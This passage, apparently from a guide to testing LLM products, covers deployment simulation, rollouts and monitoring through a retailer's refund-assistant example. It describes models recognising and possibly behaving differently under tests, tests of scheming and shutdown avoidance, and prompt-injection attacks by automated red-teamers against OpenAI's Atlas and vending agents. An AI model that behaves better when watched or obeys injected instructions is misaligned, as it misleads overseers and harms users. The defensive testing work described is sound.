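To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect imitation of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This estimate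 is encouraging but still needs testing on a new release.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they improved the simulation, and on 20 April they registered a second set, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main findings use this second set. The forecasts from before the release did not beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin.

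The second set beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers later found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047), and they advise against treating it as confirmation. They also disclose a copying error that had favoured their own method. Disclosing these errors makes the study more credible, but all the researchers work for OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on private conversations.

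Using the same judge before and after release can hide the judge's errors. If the judge misses half of all hateful replies, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict what its judge will flag.

For a typical behaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was changing system prompts during that time. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error from this variation.

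The clearest limit of simulating deployment is that it can miss rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red teaming.

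The search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their search would have revealed it before that model's release. But they ran this check after the release, on a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how likely the search is to find rarer ones.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will seem safer than it is. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that this awareness has already influenced some tests of models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

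Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests often had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

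The researchers also looked for signs of awareness in the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, it reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in a more varied collection of 746 records. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best, so this problem will probably grow.

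They also found that models tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, which complicates tests that replay conversations. Replacing the last reply, or even the last nine messages, did not remove this effect, presumably because the earlier replies still had the old model's style. OpenAI compared models from one family, which should limit the problem, but a retailer that switches suppliers would have the new model continue conversations written in another model's style.

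Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially. Recognising a test of its honesty might change a model's answers, but recognising a maths exam is less likely to. The 99% figure therefore means that traditional tests can't rule out a difference between how the model behaves for testers and for users, not that 99% of their results are wrong.

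Models can recognize some tests even in a realistic setting, because the task itself is suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models rarely do today. The institute collects records of its staff's coding work with Claude to check how realistic its test scenarios are.

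The retailer can at least remove the obvious clues. If every customer in its test database is called "Test User" and every order number starts with 000, a model could detect that it is being tested. Realistic invented names, ordinary order histories and receipts with routine details would make a better test.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions depend on other systems. Suppose the retailer replays last week's conversation with a customer about a late parcel. The parcel has since arrived, so a live order lookup would give the new model different information. If the new model tries to issue a refund, the retailer can't let it use the real payment system.

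Williams and colleagues addressed this by having another LLM imitate the tools. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 ran a command, the imitator wrote the result that the command would probably have produced. It had four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
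- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run some commands safely
- a database of earlier commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A human expert might still notice differences that this model missed.

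When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but didn't publish real rates to compare with the forecast. So there is good evidence that OpenAI can imitate agents' tools, but still little evidence that it can forecast a new agent's failures.

A good forecast also has to affect the decision, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the warning from its replays of staff coding sessions.

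### What a product team can use

The retailer could use deployment simulation whenever it changes a working product. Before rewording the system prompt, it could take a random sample of recent conversations, remove personal details, and have the new version of the assistant write the next reply in each. Records of the original order lookups could supply most of the tool results. The retailer would need to check that data protection law and its own privacy policy allow this use of customer conversations.

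A company that tests a new version by replaying past conversations should replay them with the old version too. OpenAI forecasts whether a failure rate will rise or fall by comparing two simulated rates, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Comparing a simulated rate for the new version with a real rate for the old one would leave that error in.

Sample size will be a problem for many companies. With 50,000 conversations a day, the retailer would need two weeks to collect the 700,000 that OpenAI used for GPT-5.4. A company with 100 a day would need 19 years. A smaller sample still helps with common failures. If a failure occurs once in 2,000 conversations, the retailer could expect about ten cases in 20,000 replays, but chance alone could easily produce anywhere from four to 17. A test of that size might detect a doubling of the failure rate, but almost certainly not a 20% rise.

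The accuracy that OpenAI reports may not carry over to such products. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that connect their own products to OpenAI's models. The retailer's assistant is one of those connected products, and its customers also attach files when they upload receipts.

Replays also include only the kinds of request that customers have already made. If the retailer adds a refund tool in May, April's conversations will contain few attempts to abuse it. Adversarial tests work better for a new tool, because testers can invent attacks before any customer does. Replays are better suited to changes that don't alter the product's purpose. For example, Cass could have run Tessa's old conversations through the new generative feature in 2022, provided it had kept them, and checked the replies for dieting advice.

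### A first launch with no past conversations

A team launching its first product could test it on conversations collected elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in exchange for free access. They replayed 100,000 of the chats with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

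Predictions based on WildChat are useful but weak. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that they were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where current use differs most from WildChat. The retailer could use WildChat to compare base models for abusive language or harmful advice, but it would learn almost nothing about refunds, because the people chatting with GPT-3.5 in WildChat had no orders to ask about.

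Many teams test their products by having an LLM play the customer. *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) describes how Lyft, the ride-hailing company, did this for its support agents. Each simulated customer received a goal, account details and a personality, then held a whole conversation with the agent. A judge and ordinary code checked the result, including whether the agent had granted a concession when it should have.

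In Lyft's first trial, the agent passed more than 90% of the time. It then performed poorly in production, according to *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), a report from a conference where Ung spoke. The simulated customers had been polite, patient and thorough, but real riders were impatient and often answered in one or two words. ZenML, a software vendor, calls the launch a "rude awakening" in its summary of Lyft's account, *Building Production-Scale AI Agent Evaluation Systems for Customer Care*.

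Lyft trained its simulator further on messages from real users and added personalities such as the "bypasser", who demands a human immediately. The agent's scores then fell, which Lyft took as a sign that the test had become more realistic. Ung and Sharma give neither the new score nor the size of the test set, and there is no matching pass rate from production, so the gap between test and production results can't be measured. The failures they describe are mostly about quality, but courteous simulated customers would weaken safety tests too, because they are unlikely to lie about a parcel or keep pushing after a refusal.

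Controlled experiments support Lyft's experience. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 LLM simulators facing the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages.

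Asking a simulator to act more like a person may not be enough to make it realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave one a detailed description of how people behave, it became more realistic in some ways but less realistic overall.

Simulated customers can make a task easier or harder than real customers do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 retail tasks with people in four countries. Simulations overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Chance may explain part of this, because the researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. They also found that changing only the simulator's model could shift the agent's success rate by about nine percentage points.

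Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulators also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately. A retailer that relied on simulated customers could therefore overlook a failure that mainly affects one group.

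Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks. If the results differ, the team should trust those from people. The retailer could also look through its old emails and chats with human support staff, which contain complaints in customers' own words. Customers may write differently to a machine, but these messages are closer to what the retailer needs than WildChat conversations or messages written by a polite LLM.

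### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A run of tests without a failure gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, as the earlier formula showed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same prompts by measuring each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it will produce the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces that behaviour once in 1,000 tries will usually look safe in a single test, but it is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion.

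Their method predicts how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Its advantage is that, among the most dangerous prompts, it tends to increase by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If ψ(*n*) is the score that only one in *n* prompts reaches, then for large *n*:

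ψ(*n*) ≈ *c* + *k* ln *n*

Jones and colleagues estimate *c* and *k* from the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability. The approach comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study rare floods and storms.

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 hostile prompts and sends each one many times. One prompt in 100 works at least 0.1% of the time, and the most successful prompt works 1% of the time. The score rises from −1.93 to −1.53, or about 0.4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. Two more steps of the same size bring it to about −0.72 for 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to a probability of 13%. So the retailer should expect the most successful of an attacker's 100,000 prompts to work about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the most successful prompt in its own tests.

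Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write many prompts, made forecasts from a small sample, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but the forecasts are still accurate enough to separate a risk that a company can probably ignore from one it should deal with before launch.

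In tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a company more likely to launch.

In one experiment, researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to seek power or avoid being switched off. They could forecast fairly accurately how badly the worst system prompt would make the model behave. A company that supplies a model to other businesses could use such a forecast to estimate the risk across thousands of customers' products. But the experiment tested only multiple-choice answers, which are very different from actions taken with real tools.

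The method assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Real attackers adapt, which breaks this assumption. The forecast also depends on only ten scores, and an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate. The researchers used generated prompts for both the small and the large sets, so they tested whether the method works for a larger number of prompts, but not whether it can predict what happens after a real launch.

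Measuring a small chance that a prompt will produce a harmful answer can also take thousands of tries per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of tries by altering a model's internal signals to create a less safe version. They collect harmful answers from that version and weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the less safe version. If the less safe version is 20 times as likely to write a certain answer, that answer counts as one-twentieth of a failure. This gave reliable estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer tries.

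They also repeated prompts far more than Broadwater's 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sent once, but to 74% when each was sent 10,000 times. Even an innocuous rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one phrasing may be badly wrong for another.

A retailer that rents its model can't alter the model's internal signals, so it would have to get these estimates from its supplier or switch to an open model. It can still use Jones and colleagues' method by sending the model its most worrying prompts a few hundred times each. That could reveal a refund trick that works once in 100 tries, but not one that works once in 100,000.

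## How does testing continue during rollout and after launch?

After launch, companies try new versions on a small share of users, check samples of live conversations and keep attacking the running product. The first two methods reveal a failure only after it has reached a real person, so they are better suited to mistakes the company can reverse, such as a wrongful refund, than to mistakes it can't.

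### What makes earlier results out of date

A test result applies to the version the team tested. In *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, Zhou (2026) points out that a supplier's new model, a reworded prompt or an updated document can change how a product behaves without any visible change to its code.

A company can delay one of these changes by pinning its model, which means requesting a fixed version from the supplier instead of the latest one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model and rerunning the tests after even a minor update. But *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release, and it advises teams to treat a move to a new model as a separate release.

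*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes two model changes at Tursio, the authors' company, which makes a tool for searching business databases. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down the first model, but only three months' notice for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. With the original prompts, the product passed all its regression tests on the first model, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. The developers had tuned those prompts to the first model, so some loss was likely even with a better one. Rewriting the prompts raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%.

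Tursio's failures were about quality, such as not sorting results by date, but a safety rule could fail in the same way. GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely than its predecessor and infers less. If the retailer's prompt says "refund customers whose parcels are lost", one model may check the delivery records first, while its successor may refund any customer who reports a lost parcel.

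Pinning a model version may not prevent other changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which a database function passed every test with one Claude model, then failed one of them the next day with the same model. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed its infrastructure without notice. One failure is weak evidence of that, since model outputs vary from run to run, but a team that repeats a few fixed tests every day could tell a lasting change from a chance failure.

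An LLM judge's verdicts can also change when its underlying model is updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of a judge sometimes contradicted human verdicts that the older version had matched.

A change in who uses a system matters as much as a change in its software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant said it "changes the stakes" whether a system's users are children or doctors. For example, an answer about cleaning products that is adequate for an adult may be dangerous for a twelve-year-old.

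The table matches each kind of change to the tests the retailer should rerun. It is a suggested minimum, and nobody has measured how many failures it would catch.

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| New base model, or a new filter from the supplier | Everything, including fresh attacks and replays of recent conversations, followed by a new gradual rollout |
| Reworded system prompt | Ordinary tests and saved attacks, several times each on the old and new versions |
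| Edited returns policy | Questions about the changed rule, and a check that retrieval no longer fetches the old one |
| New tool or wider permissions | Code tests of what the tool accepts, and new attacks written for it by a person |
| New country, language or age group | The dangerous subjects again, in those users' language and with their likely questions |
| New LLM judge | Old answers that already have human verdicts |
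| New attack method in the news or the logs | That attack and variations on it, against the version now in use |
| No known change | A small fixed set every day |

### Who gets the new version first

Employees usually test the product first because they can report problems directly to the developers. But the retailer's employees know the returns policy and have no reason to cheat, so they will miss a lot unless somebody asks them to act as dishonest customers. Outside volunteers use the product more like real customers do. They have agreed to put up with mistakes and will probably report them, but that also means they are more patient than the average customer with a missing parcel.

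Engineers next release the product to a small share of ordinary users, which they call a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to send the change to only some users, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgment. The second is the hardest for an LLM-powered product, because a crash shows up in the server records at once, but a wrongful refund looks like a short conversation with a satisfied customer.

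Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes this stage as a check for obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, lasting from a few hours to about a day. It seems to work well for such faults. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. This is Waze's own estimate for ordinary software, and it would be rash to assume that canary releases work as well against hidden instructions in receipts.

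If nothing goes wrong, the share of users with the new version grows. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) separates the small early shares, which limit risk, from a later A/B test, which gives the new version to half the users to make the comparison as precise as possible. Developers may change the feature during the early stages but not afterwards, and a change that fundamentally alters the product restarts the cycle. Under that rule, the retailer's assistant would go back to 1% of users if it got a new base model, but not if developers only corrected a spelling mistake.

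The choice of measure matters, as it did with the flattering ChatGPT update. If the retailer compares versions by customer satisfaction, the one that gives refunds most freely may score highest.

### What a 1% rollout can show

At 1% of traffic, the assistant handles 500 conversations a day. Suppose it pays a wrongful refund in one of every 2,000 conversations on average. After two days and 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one wrongful refund is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 39%. A team that goes to full traffic after two days without one has learned very little about this kind of failure.

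| | 1% of traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 500 | 50,000 |
| Chance that the failure occurs within two days | 39% | Almost 100% |
| Time to reach 6,000 conversations | 12 days | About 3 hours |
| Expected wrongful refunds in a week | 1.75 | 175 |

Noticing a change in the rate takes even longer. Collecting the 20,000 conversations that might reveal a doubling takes 40 days at 1% of traffic and less than ten hours at full traffic, because the amount of evidence is proportional to the traffic.

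The harm from an undiscovered failure is roughly:

expected harm = conversations per day × failure rate × days until the fix × harm per failure

The number of days until the fix includes the wait until the failure first happens and the delay before somebody notices and repairs it. A small rollout makes the wait longer, but it reduces losses only during the delay. If the retailer noticed the first wrongful refund and switched the assistant off at once, it would lose one refund whether the assistant was handling 1% of traffic or all of it. If wrongful refunds take a week to come to light and cost $80 each, the retailer loses about $140 in that week at 1%, compared with $14,000 at full traffic.

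A small rollout saves the most money on failures that take a long time to notice, but a short rollout can miss those failures completely. Twelve days at 1% of traffic give a 95% chance that the failure has happened, but the retailer may not have noticed it by then. If it compares refunds with delivery records only at the end of each month, it could finish a rollout that looks clean and go to full traffic with about three bad refunds already in its accounts.

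The 39% figure also assumes that failures occur at random. Twelve days of testing in October would miss any failures involving returns of Christmas presents. Fraudsters may not have found the assistant yet, or they may find it and come back every day. If the retailer randomly assigns each conversation to a version, a fraudster can start new conversations until one reaches the assistant. Assigning each customer account to one version prevents this unless the fraudster opens more accounts.

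Companies choose the pace of a rollout in several ways. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) compares schedules based on time, risk, and the amount of data needed for a reliable comparison. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) develops the risk-based approach, in which the company sets a budget for the harm it will accept and uses the results so far to determine how many users to include in the next stage.

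Suppose the retailer will accept $800 in wrongful refunds while it tests a new version, and needs a week to check refunds against delivery records. If it fears a failure rate of one in 2,000, it can send 5% of conversations to the new version, for an expected loss of about $700 that week. At 10%, the expected loss would be $1,400. The retailer should stay at 5% or below until it has checked the first week's refunds, even if the chats seem to be going well.

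A slow rollout also delays good changes for most users, which is serious when the change is a safety fix. If the new version fixes a known way to steal refunds, a 1% rollout leaves 99% of conversations on the vulnerable version.

### Checking live conversations

Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* check their agents' work in real time. An LLM judge scores its confidence in every final response. If the score is above a set threshold, the system accepts the response. Otherwise, it sends the request to a human expert. Experts also check a fixed share of the accepted responses, for example 5%, and the developers use the experts' findings to correct the prompts.

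The extra 5% is meant to catch the judge's mistakes. Suppose the assistant, at full traffic, attempts 25 wrongful refunds a day and the judge confidently passes five of them. A 5% sample would include one of those five every four days on average, and the retailer would have paid about 20 wrongful refunds by then. That is slow, but without the sample nobody would learn that the judge was missing them.

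At full traffic, reading 5% of conversations means reading 2,500 a day. At two minutes each, that is full-time work for more than ten people. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling up human review during a rapid rollout among the main barriers to monitoring. The retailer would do better to choose which conversations it reads. If one in 20 ends in a refund, the same 2,500 readings would cover every refund instead of 5% of all conversations. At 1% of traffic, two people could read nearly all 500 daily conversations, but the team loses this advantage of a small rollout if it only watches a dashboard.

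Ordinary code can catch some failures without human review. For example, it can compare every refund with the delivery records each night, which would shorten the delay in the formula above from a month to a day.

Anthropic describes live monitoring as the way to see what users really do, but warns that it is reactive and that live data don't come with correct answers to check against. Its guide suggests sorting through user feedback constantly and reading a sample of conversations every week. User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but they are patchy. A participant in a NIST workshop said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy, so the surveys would miss a successful fraudster.

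### Attacking the live product

Red teaming can continue after launch, and it is the only method here that can find a failure before a customer or a criminal does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent can click and type for the user, and it reads emails and web pages that anyone might have written. The attacking model writes a hidden instruction, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it several times based on the response. It also receives the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

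In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also produced strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model to resist the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users. It did not publish success rates before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

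OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker, also called GPT-Red, that targeted an agent much like the retailer's assistant. The agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In a separate comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%.

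OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That result is impressive, but the model was trained against this same attacker, so a different one might succeed more often.

The retailer can't copy most of this, because OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red and a company that rents its model can't retrain it. The retailer can still run the tools from earlier sections against a full copy of the assistant, then repeat the successful attacks on the live product from its own accounts, in case the copy differs from what customers use. When an attack works, the retailer can narrow a permission, add a filter or report the problem to its supplier.

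Rao and colleagues list the best interval for monitoring among the field's open questions. If the retailer tests every 30 days, a new trick that appears at a random time will be available for an average of 15 days before the next test. The retailer should therefore test on a schedule in addition to using the triggers in the table.

### Turning an escaped failure into a permanent test

Suppose a customer's receipt contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant followed it and paid. The developers could fix this by rewording the prompt, but a later edit might undo the fix. To guard against that, they can save the conversation with its order records, remove the personal details, and confirm that the unrepaired version still fails on it. Then they make the repair and keep the case in the test suite.

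Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, studied a way of growing a test set along with the prompt. They first interviewed five practitioners, who described an endless cycle of new surprises and prompt edits. One could get people to review the results only about once a month. Lee and Kahng then built a system that does the following:

1. It generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly.
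2. The user marks a wrong answer and explains why it is wrong.
3. The system writes three similar inputs, to see whether the explanation holds for them too.
4. It suggests a change to the prompt.
5. It adds all the cases to the test set and runs the new prompt on the whole set.

Sixteen university students used this system and a plain prompt editor, for up to ten minutes each, to write rules for moderating online comments. Their test sets averaged 14.2 items with the system and 7.9 with the editor, and 51.9% of the items they added with the system exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% with the editor. The prompts they wrote with the system also agreed better with their own judgements on 20 comments set aside for evaluation (an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.56).

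The plain editor had no help from a language model, so some of that gain may come from having an assistant at all. A simulation in the same paper is more useful here. One round of repair raised accuracy from 40.3% to 42.8% without the explanation and the similar cases, and to 50.2% with them. Fixing only the example that went wrong therefore seems to help little. The retailer should test its receipt as a photograph, in Polish and with the instruction reworded. However, students moderating comments for ten minutes are in a very different situation from a team defending a refund tool.

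It should also save some genuine receipts as test cases. Anthropic's guide warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided products. If the tests covered only fraud, an assistant that refused every refund would pass them all.

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) shows how a high average score can mask failures. The pilot tested an agent that greets visitors in the lobby of a financial institution in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. Meng asked it 27 questions in each language, and an LLM judge gave the 81 answers an average score of 23.15 out of 24. But for 14 of the 27 questions, the score differed between languages. For one question, the English answer got 24 and the Cantonese answer got 15, yet the judge still labelled the Cantonese answer "excellent". The judge also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages,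 which it could not assess because it saw only one answer at a time.

Some of these differences may be noise from the judge, since there are no human verdicts to check it against. But someone has to compare the answers to find inconsistencies, as with New York's chatbot.

Meng proposes keeping a record of each failure until it is repaired, then retesting the question along with similar questions and its versions in other languages. The team would close the case after three consecutive clean batches. The pilot did not test this procedure, and Meng calls the number three a compromise. Three clean batches are weak evidence of a repair when a model's answers vary between runs. If each batch sends the original question once, a failure that still occurs one time in five has a 51% chance of passing all three. Sending the question 60 times would take little effort and would have a 95% chance of catching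 a failure that occurs only one time in 20.

Someone has to keep the test suite up to date as it grows. When the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, every test in which the correct response is to refuse a return on day 45 becomes wrong. Tests built from old failures also provide little information about new situations. Tripathi and colleagues found that their regression tests protected existing uses but could not show whether the product was ready for the next model, so they built a second set of 110 questions from customers' real work, including reworded and vaguer versions.

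### When live testing is the wrong way to learn

Customers in a 1% rollout are in a test they never agreed to. The usual defence, that releasing to everybody at once would be a bigger experiment with no comparison group, holds for dangers the company doesn't know about. It doesn't justify giving some customers a version the company already suspects is less safe, just to measure the difference. In an ordinary rollout, the retailer can at least tell customers that the assistant is new and offer them a person instead.

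Asking for volunteers addresses consent but produces unrepresentative evidence. Excluding vulnerable customers has a similar drawback, because it protects them during the trial but leaves the retailer without evidence of how the product affects them at full launch.

**Privacy** limits how much a retailer can check conversations. People tell a shop assistant about illnesses, divorces and deaths when they explain why they want to return something. The retailer can remove names and delete records early, but Rao and colleagues cite work showing that times and details of activity may still identify a person, and that automatic detectors miss much sensitive material. The conversations that most need human judgement, such as one with a customer in distress, are often the most private. A sensible approach is to check order records with code first, then use an LLM judge, and have a person read only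 flagged conversations and a small sample. Customers should still know that somebody may read what they write.

Some harms are so serious that even one case is unacceptable, so no share of live traffic is small enough to test for them safely. A limited rollout is also likely to miss them if they are rare. Suppose the assistant reveals a customer's address to a stalker once in a million conversations. Twelve days at 1% of traffic would have a 0.6% chance of showing the problem, but at full traffic it would happen about once every 20 days.

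The retailer has to prevent such failures by design. If the software never passes addresses to the model, no trick can get the model to reveal one. When the assistant must be able to take an action, a person can approve it first. Atlas asks its user to confirm a purchase or an email, and one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to diagnose faults in computer systems, but engineers make the repairs.

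It matters who gives the approval. The user of Atlas is the likely victim of an attack and has good reason to refuse. In the retailer's chat, the person asked to confirm a refund may be the thief, so an employee has to approve it instead. But an employee who approves 2,500 refunds a day will soon stop reading the requests. The retailer should therefore require an employee's approval only for large or unusual refunds, and have code check the rest against the delivery records before any money is sent.
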